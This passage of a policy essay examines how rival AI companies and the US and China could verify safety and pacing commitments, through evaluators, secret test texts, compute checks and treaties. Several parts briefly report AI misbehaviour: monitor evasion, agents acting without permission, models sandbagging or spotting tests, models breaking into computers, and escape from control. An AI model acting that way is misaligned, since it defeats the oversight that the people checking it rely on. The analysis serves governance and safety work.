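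Tests of this kind also need replacing as models improve. METR could establish only that Mythos Preview handled tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because its tests did not go much higher. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, warned that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Rivals would find it hard to enforce a threshold near the top of a test's range.

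Computing power is easier to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of it as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". But monitors can count chip-hours more easily than they can determine what the chips were used for, and a company might relabel a capabilities experiment as safety work.

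In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) write that reasonable experts should mostly agree on how a definition classifies each activity, and that limiting the activities it covers should slow AI progress considerably, even if companies rename or rearrange their work to avoid the limit. A definition that counted everything a company does would meet these conditions, but it would also prevent companies from using their remaining computing power for safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore propose a narrower definition that counts doubtful cases as capabilities work.

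The table suggests how a rival could check each measure. No rivals have used these checks to enforce a limit on each other.

| Measure | Possible check | What the rival would learn | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Run the base model on a shared secret text | How good the developer's pretraining is | Both companies published curves; the shared text is an untried idea |
| Overall capability | Run agreed benchmarks in sealed hardware | Particular strengths and weaknesses, if it sees separate scores | Outsiders score public models; an enforced limit is untried |
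| Evading monitors | Set harmless forbidden tasks and count how many the monitors miss | How to get past the monitors | Anthropic proposes tracking it; a limit is untried |
| AI-led research | Have an assessor sample work records and repeat a fixed task | How fast the developer's research is accelerating | Anthropic published figures; a limit is untried |
| Oversight of agents | Have an assessor pick agents' actions at random and see who reviewed them | Gaps that an attacker could use | Anthropic published figures; a limit is untried |
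| Compute allocation | Compare declared work with chip counts and network records | Research priorities and perhaps the date of the next model | Anthropic published figures; checks by a rival are untried |

Oversight of agents may be the most awkward of these to trade. A company can tell a rival that it reviews 90 percent of its agents' actions without revealing much detail, but to confirm the figure, the rival would have to learn something about the other 10 percent.

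### A secret text both sides would use

Testing both companies' models on the same secret text would put their results on a common scale, though nobody has tried this yet. A neutral body would collect new writing and code that neither company could have trained on. Each company's base model would then run on this text in sealed hardware, which would report the loss per character. The text should cover many subjects, because OpenAI's figures come only from code and may be a poor measure of a model's knowledge of biology.

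The text would have to be long enough to give a precise result. If the losses on individual tokens varied independently with a standard deviation of 1.5, an average over 250,000 tokens, about two novels, would have a standard error of 1.5/√250,000, or 0.003. That is enough to distinguish a loss of 0.69 from one of 0.70. Real text repeats itself, so its token losses are not fully independent, and the rivals would need a longer text.

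A rival also could not work out the base model's loss from the finished product, because customers never use the base model and reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions. The rival would need evidence that the finished model was trained from the base model that passed, and proofs about training are not yet practical for models of this size. The developer could at least give its rival a hash commitment to the base model on the day pretraining ended, so that the developer could not substitute a weaker one later.

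### A proof that the loss is above the minimum

Loss suits zero-knowledge proofs well because it is an exact calculation that needs no expert judge. A developer could prove that its model had a loss above 0.70 on an agreed text without revealing the exact figure. A proof covering 250,000 tokens would take about four hours on one processor, at the speed reported for FlashProve and with the same assumptions as for test X. No AI company has offered a rival such a proof.

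The rivals would need a new text for each proof because the developer has to see the text. A valid proof would not rule out sabotage. Using a secret text in sealed hardware would not rule it out either, but it would stop the developer from sabotaging the model on that text alone.

For this reason, a loss threshold is safer as a trigger for extra testing than as permission to continue. Pachocki also wants shared norms for evaluating models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range by the time anyone first uses such models. If a company says its model has reached this range, its rival has little reason to suspect exaggeration, and both can start the agreed tests. A company that reports a loss just above the range every time should be checked more closely.

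### A trusted assessor

An assessor inside the company could look for sabotage by reading the training code and talking to the staff, then report a conclusion without disclosing the evidence. METR has already done something similar at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

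The arrangement protected Anthropic's secrets, and METR kept the right to say that it had relied on redacted material. But a rival reading the report could not judge the reasoning for itself. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another assessor might have reached a different conclusion from it.

An assessor with access to both companies could run both base models on the same text, check the training code for sabotage, and tell each company only whether the other had crossed the limit. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced such an arrangement, and both would have to accept that the assessor would know how far apart their capabilities were.

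## Exchanges between rival AI companies

Rival companies have so far exchanged less than a shared assessor would require. The most direct case was in summer 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

### Testing a competitor's model

OpenAI ran its safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic ran its tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on the market. Each company used the other's developer API, and each switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published their findings on August 27, 2025.

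Neither company's models did clearly better overall. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help simulated users make drugs or biological weapons, but judged that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models. OpenAI found that Claude protected hidden instructions well but was easier to persuade to break its safety rules than o3 and o4-mini. On a factual accuracy test, Claude declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes. Both companies warned against exact comparisons because each knew its own models far better than the other's.

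OpenAI and Anthropic kept their weights, training methods and unreleased models private. Anthropic's tests did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI launched after the tests but before publication. Each company therefore revealed little beyond what a determined customer could have found out.

The exchange survived a commercial dispute. In early August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but would still allow access for safety tests. But the exercise has not become routine. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, the two companies came close to agreeing on a similar one in 2026 but did not.

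### Promises with an escape clause

Some companies' safety policies take their rivals' behavior into account. When OpenAI announced a new version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

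Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause. Under it, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection, and would then press the US government to regulate. Time reported that Anthropic went further when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It dropped a promise to stop training models whose safeguards weren't ready, and promised a delay only if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

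A clause like this makes a safety commitment easier to make, because the company knows it won't be stuck with a safeguard that a reckless competitor lacks. It also gives competitors a reason to match the safeguard, since doing so keeps the first company's safeguard in place.

But as with other conditional promises, the company that wants out judges whether the condition has been met. A clause that any single competitor can trigger is also fragile. If a company has four competitors, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of dropping a safeguard in a given year, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one will. If the others have similar clauses, one company's lapse, or a mistaken report of one, could lead them all to lower their standards in turn.

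A company could keep its present safeguards whatever happened, and promise to add a stronger one once a neutral evaluator confirmed that a named rival had added it. If the rival never added it, nobody would be less safe than before.

### From a staff statement to a White House accord

In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies called for tools to slow AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nolan reports that they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. They also described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", in a passage that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces in his newsletter.

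In September Amodei proposed pacing AI development in three steps. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, which does not require a halt to training. First, each leading company would have embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step whether or not anyone followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

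Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thought the discussion was "putting the cart before the horse", because companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR, the nonprofit most likely to do the checking, but was writing in a personal capacity. Her objection is weaker for promises about dates, computing or who may use a model, because evaluators can check these without a theory of what makes AI safe.

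On September 29, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies are supposed to set up:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
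2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of the six promises depends on what the other companies do. Each company's auditors report to its own board, so Google would not learn from OpenAI's auditors whether OpenAI had kept its promise. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually make their audits comparable.

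### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced its first embedded team on October 15. Six METR employees received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can make them remove some sensitive findings.

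Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious users, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see that information and publish their conclusions. A rival checking a limit on training would want the computing and training details.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

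METR now works inside both companies, so it is an obvious candidate to check a reciprocal promise between them. It has also worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR says it is funded by donations, though companies give it free access to their models. The drawback is that one small organization ends up holding secrets from several competitors.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a code name. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to public models in March, and that in May someone tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information but called both incidents near misses.

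### What METR could publish

Since at least October 2025, METR has had access to material that the public could not see. Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of a later report that included five passages missing from the public version.

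The widest exchange was a trial in February and March 2026, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning, and see private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one about the industry. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small operations without human permission, but could not make them hard to shut down.

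No company had to show anything to its competitors, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. That probably made it easier for all four to take part, but it also made the report useless for checking whether a particular rival had kept a promise. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could also withdraw without METR disclosing this, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left.

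The terms have varied since then. In September, METR (2026) summarized its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could edit the text. Anthropic could veto the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but removed nothing.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do to the publication | What happened |
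|---|---|---|
| Trial with four companies, February–March | Redact private details or leave silently | Companies removed some supporting details |
| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final wording |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment report, October | Veto it or redact any part | No redactions |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November | Redact any private information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

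Veto power is a poor predictor of how much a company will hide. The October review relied only on a risk report that Anthropic had written, so it contained little that Anthropic needed to remove. For the November assessment, METR spent weeks examining Anthropic's data and found much more that a competitor could use.

### Twice as fast

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best available measure of how much a leading company will let outsiders reveal. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. METR held about 15 interviews and examined figures on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic provided free access to its models.

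METR's access also had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR had to rely on Anthropic's records of how the models performed.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

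METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speedup. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for a training run to finish.

The report also shows how public and private statements can differ. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its best estimate was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. Saying "about two" would have told readers more, though the public statement was not false.

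In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two rivals would need a much more exact threshold, since a company and an evaluator who has seen its data can disagree about one the company wrote itself.

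### What a competitor could learn from the report

A competitor reading the report would learn that Anthropic had progressed about twice as fast over one year as it had before. The published graph also includes scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so a competitor watching only product launches would have underestimated Anthropic's progress.

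Because Anthropic made the redactions to avoid helping other developers, competitors also know that there is something worth discovering, or stealing.

The report leaves out most of what METR learned about training, and Mowshowitz points out that it also omits the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A competitor therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's progress is about to slow down or speed up further.

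Suppose Anthropic had promised its rivals to keep its rate of improvement below a fixed multiple of the old rate. METR's report would be reasonable evidence of compliance if the limit were 4, and would suggest a violation if it were 1.2. If the limit were 2, the report could not show whether Anthropic had complied, and outsiders could not examine the hidden evidence to narrow the range. Brinsa notes that METR's team was not unanimous.

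METR could make such a report more useful to a rival, without revealing any methods, by stating whether the hidden evidence overall supported a higher or lower figure than the published evidence. This would disclose about one bit of information. Mowshowitz already suspects that the hidden case for a speedup is stronger. A second evaluator could also study the same material and use a hash commitment to fix its estimate before seeing METR's. If the two estimates agreed, readers would depend less on one group's judgment of evidence that METR says has several plausible interpretations.

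On December 4, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused even a British parliamentary committee's request for the full report. White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't justify keeping it from the committee.

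Byrne's solution of sharing the report in confidence makes sense for legislators, who do not build competing models, but it would not work for OpenAI or Google, because a competitor that read the report would still learn its contents.

### Anthropic's steps on November 30

Anthropic went further at the end of November, again without waiting for its rivals. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, but would continue smaller research projects. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

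The training delay may be a small sacrifice. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

The steps are still useful as models for a reciprocal deal, because some are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a company has started selling a new model. An embedded evaluator could confirm when a pretraining run begins, which outsiders can't see, and reveal almost nothing else. The 14-day wait is the hardest to check, because the evaluator would have to examine who used the model and decide which work counted as capabilities research.

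### What antitrust law allows

If OpenAI agreed to match those steps, the two companies could run into antitrust law. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

In 1969 the US government sued the country's main carmakers, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have a better motive, but that might not protect them from an antitrust suit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings. Under that ruling, companies cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, and have to take that argument to Congress instead.

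Trump's signature would not protect the companies from antitrust liability either. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies gained no immunity for fixing prices because federal officials had known and approved. The accord itself is probably safe because it doesn't restrict release dates, but the regular meetings would be riskier if executives began discussing those dates.

Competitors are much freer to jointly ask for a law, because American courts generally protect joint appeals to government. "Pacing the Frontier" was such an appeal, although its signatories were individual employees.

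A shared evaluator would also have to be careful, because courts can find an illegal agreement between competitors who never spoke to each other if a middleman passed assurances between them. METR might become that middleman if it told Anthropic that OpenAI would delay a model as long as Anthropic did the same. Publishing each company's compliance would be safer than passing private messages between them.

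Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. A favorable answer would not stop private lawsuits like the one four subscribers filed in September, so only Congress could remove most of the risk.

### Promises without penalties

The White House accord contains no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts Amodei, who called the accord only "a start", with Trump's adviser David Sacks, who presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company. Months after those warnings, OpenAI's models started breaking into other organizations' computers.

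In a letter a few weeks earlier, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), House of Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah had asked the UK's AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face incident.

Evaluators who depend on a company's consent also have limited power over it. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations influenced how it designed its trial, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

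Amodei answers that reputation can partly replace a penalty. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that applicants may praise a practice just to get hired. He also considers Anthropic's standards far too low, so he sees little benefit in persuading others to copy them.

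This kind of pressure works best for practices that applicants and customers can see. It would do little to stop a company from secretly training a model it had promised not to train.

Some voluntary promises become legally binding. California's 2025 law requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But if a company stood to gain $100 million by breaking a promise, a $1 million fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught, unless it also lost the gain. A company might also be able to relax its safeguards without violating its framework, if the framework contains an escape clause that allows it.

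Amodei wants Congress to replace voluntary promises with a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development. States could still pass stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied. Such a law would make the promises enforceable and resolve much of the antitrust problem, but only for companies within reach of American courts.

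Until then, companies could at least give up the right to withdraw from an evaluation silently, by all agreeing at the start that the evaluator will announce any departure. A company that left to hide a violation would then have to explain itself to its rivals, customers and staff.

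## Which commitments experts judge tradable

Reputation helps enforce only the promises that outsiders can see, and rivals have never tested most other promises with each other. Governments and companies therefore have to rely partly on the judgement of experts, who have held workshops, reviewed research and consulted colleagues. These experts largely agree on which promises are easiest to check, but not on whether those promises are worth much.

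### The 2023 workshop

In 2023, OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to propose confidence-building measures for AI. The participants heard presentations and then worked in small groups. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list what they came up with:

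- crisis hotlines
- sharing information about incidents
- published documents on each model's abilities and risks
- watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content
- joint attempts to break a model's safeguards, and joint crisis simulations
- sharing datasets and tests

Shoker and colleagues prefer small, voluntary measures to treaties because fewer parties have to agree and governments risk less credibility on steps they can easily change or drop. These measures can later grow into formal rules. Shoker and colleagues also argue that making models safer and making them more capable are separate lines of research, so rivals could share the safety work and keep the rest to themselves.

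Rivals have since tried some of these ideas. The United States and China agreed in 2026 to set up an incident channel, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. But the workshop participants listed proposals without voting on them, and Shoker and colleagues warn that the measures are not equally feasible. None of the 23 named authors worked at a Chinese institution, so the list is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

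### Where rivals could do research together

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and 20 colleagues (2025) looked at joint research rather than commitments. They identified four risks: joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm. They judged verification research and writing shared protocols to be less risky in these ways than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations.

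Experts judge verification research tradable because a method for confirming what a developer already knows about its model rarely makes the model more capable. The main danger is that a partner who helps write the checking software could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are also tradable because they mostly record what both sides already know, although states sometimes use standards bodies to favor their own companies.

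Experts judge evaluations less tradable because testing for a dangerous ability means trying to draw out the model's best performance, which can reveal ways to improve it. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives a rival a way to measure progress toward it. Tests for bias or false statements avoid most of these problems.

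The ranking does not apply directly to safety commitments. Two countries could safely design an inspection together and still refuse to admit the inspectors. Bucknall and colleagues also did not compare the benefits, so the safest area for joint work may not be the most useful.

### What states could check, now and later

Harack and colleagues estimated how well states could verify several kinds of agreement today, and how well they could after five years of serious effort.

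| Agreement | Today | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the giver can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

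Promises about testing, training and approved models are mostly rules about data center computing, which states can't yet verify. The headline finding that states could already verify many AI agreements is therefore less encouraging for safety commitments than it sounds. The judgment that states could verify these rules after five years depends on special monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides have checked. For weapons, the main obstacle is political, because armed forces do not want a rival examining how their weapons work, and more engineering would not change that.

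Scher and Thiergart reviewed the research and talked to experts about three tasks: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that test results are genuine. They found that most methods need years of development, but physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately.

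One of the more promising methods is to limit how much data can leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside. If several such groups trained a model with 100 billion parameters together, each might have to send up to 200 gigabytes of adjustments at every step, at two bytes per parameter. An answer of 1,000 tokens is only a few kilobytes, so the slow connection would let the chips serve customers but keep them from joining a large training run. Better methods of training across distant sites would weaken the limit by reducing the data the groups have to exchange.

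Scher and Thiergart assume that governments already want an agreement enough to accept intrusive checks, so their survey cannot show whether governments would accept them. Both worked on the survey at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 update, adds that models' abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

### The proposal for a halt

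The same institute has drafted a far more demanding agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

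Under the agreement, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. It would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

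The proposed agreement includes the research ban because better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. Without the ban, a legal training run of 10^24 operations two years into the agreement could produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10^24 operations at the start, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-R1 took.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt might last decades, sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, expose secrets through inspections and give governments powers they could abuse. They still support it because they expect superintelligence built with current methods to escape human control, and consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. A reader who thinks the danger is much smaller could accept their analysis of verification and still reject the halt.

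### A joint Chinese and Western paper

On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum published the paper on US-China verification by Shih and colleagues. It is better evidence of what specialists in both countries can agree on than the earlier studies are, because its 12 authors include Song Yuxin, Lu Chuanying, Zhang Xueyu and Wang Dong. They draw on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could and could not verify together, then discuss how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete, checkable claims.

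Both governments endorse keeping advanced AI under human control, for example, but no inspector could confirm that they were doing it. Evidence could support or refute a more specific claim, such as that a particular data center ran only approved models in March. The paper's three approaches would supply different kinds of evidence for that claim. With oversight, an auditor might examine the records and question the staff. With proof, the operator might show cryptographically that a random sample of replies came from an approved model. With infrastructure, chips or network devices might record what ran.

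Shih and colleagues call the approaches complementary. A cryptographic proof hides the weights but cannot find an undeclared chip. An inspector might find the chip, but would see more of the site. They do not present these methods as ready for a treaty. Some are more mature than others, and the two countries would still need more research, testing and talks with officials and companies to find arrangements both could accept.

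Several of these studies share authors, so they are not fully independent. Robert Trager of Oxford co-wrote the 2023 workshop paper, the study of joint research and the Oxford report on verification. Aaron Scher worked on the Oxford report and both MIRI papers, and Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on the study of joint research and the joint paper. The studies may agree partly because the field is small and its members read and advise one another.

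### Other Chinese views

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that cooperation can come before trust, as it did in Cold War arms control, contrary to the common advice to rebuild trust first. Dong also argues that modern cryptography can prove what a model did without revealing its weights or data. Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to decide together which abilities to test and what evidence to require before a release.

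Dong mainly objects to who sets the standards. American institutions write the tests for American products, and companies decide who gets early access to a model such as Anthropic's Mythos. In Dong's view, access follows political alliances more than safety records, and terms such as "frontier threshold" help justify export controls. Dong also concedes that, from Washington, a safety pledge that outsiders cannot verify looks nearly worthless. Beijing would probably reject a threshold that the United States drafted alone, even if it were technically sound. Dong would still expect disputes over where to draw red lines and where test data come from, and warns that models may behave differently when they recognize a test.

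Lu Chuanying, who co-wrote the joint paper, had earlier proposed treating each field differently. *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (Lu and Cai, 2025) recommends managing competition in basic research, cooperating on risk research, looking for complementary strengths in civilian uses, and focusing on crisis management in security. That approach would favor incident notices and joint risk studies over limits on military AI.

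In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) also wants practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao notes in the Chinese version, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), that the heads of the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Z.ai have recently spoken publicly about safety assessment and responsible deployment.

Xiao is deputy director of the Tsinghua center where Dong is a fellow. The center has long-standing ties with the Brookings Institution in Washington, so these writers may be more open to cooperation than Chinese officials are. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel cites an accusation in a Chinese state media article that the United States is mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Dong makes a similar complaint but concludes that the two countries need jointly designed checks.

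### The candidates compared

The table combines these judgements with evidence from trials and past agreements. "Demonstrated" means someone has shown it at least once with real systems or real governments, though not necessarily between rivals. "Designed" means a worked-out plan exists, and "conjectured" means the entry is a judgement.

| Commitment | What the verifier checks | How well it can check now | What the check discloses | Who gains more |
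|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Whether every serious incident led to a notice (designed) | Poorly, unless outsiders notice the incident (demonstrated) | A hint of what the system can do (demonstrated) | Whoever receives the warning (conjectured) |
| Shared testing methods | Whether the method works (demonstrated) | Well, since the receiver can try it (demonstrated) | Sometimes, ways to draw out more ability (demonstrated) | The side with less testing experience (conjectured) |
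| Sealed test before release | One model's score and fingerprint (demonstrated) | Well between partners (demonstrated); doubtfully between hostile states (conjectured) | The score, and perhaps the model's size (designed) | The laggard, which learns where the leader stands (conjectured) |
| Approved models only | Whether recorded replies match a listed model (demonstrated) | Well in small trials (demonstrated); not yet across whole data centers (designed) | How busy the chips are and roughly how many there are (designed) | Probably neither (conjectured) |
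| Notice of large training runs | Whether declared runs account for the chips' time (designed) | Roughly, if inspectors can count the chips (designed) | Total capacity and the timing of new models (designed) | The laggard, which gets a warning (conjectured) |
| Limit on training compute | The operations used in each run (designed) | Partly, with inspections and slow outside connections (designed) | Where the chips are and some of what they do (designed) | The laggard, if the limit stops the leader first (conjectured) |
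| Measured capability threshold | A score on an agreed secret test (designed) | Poorly, since a model can underperform (conjectured) | Roughly how capable the best model is (designed) | The laggard, for the same reason (conjectured) |
| Security standard for weights | Whether staff follow the rules (designed) | Partly, through audits and interviews (conjectured) | Weak points in the defenses (conjectured) | The side with more valuable weights (conjectured) |
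| Halt to training and research | Whether large runs and banned research have stopped (designed) | Better for idle data centers than for researchers (conjectured) | Where the chips are and what researchers do (designed) | The laggard, since the leader gives up its lead (conjectured) |

Every entry in the last column is conjecture, although a government might care about that column most. The promises rivals can check best, such as sharing a testing method, also restrict them least.

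### Modest steps or strong limits

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two governments to exchange technical advice without negotiating anything like an arms control deal. The governments would discuss cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, but not export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends a similar approach called "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own safety work with limited help from the other.

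The best argument for modest steps is that the two governments could take them now. Each side would benefit even if the other did nothing more, so neither has to wait for perfect verification. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that such work is in the United States' national security interest even if it does not trust China, share its frontier models or slow its own development. Talks would also let technical staff agree on terms and meet the people they would have to call in a crisis. A failed negotiation over strong limits could put even these talks at risk. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes that past US-China efforts turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues.

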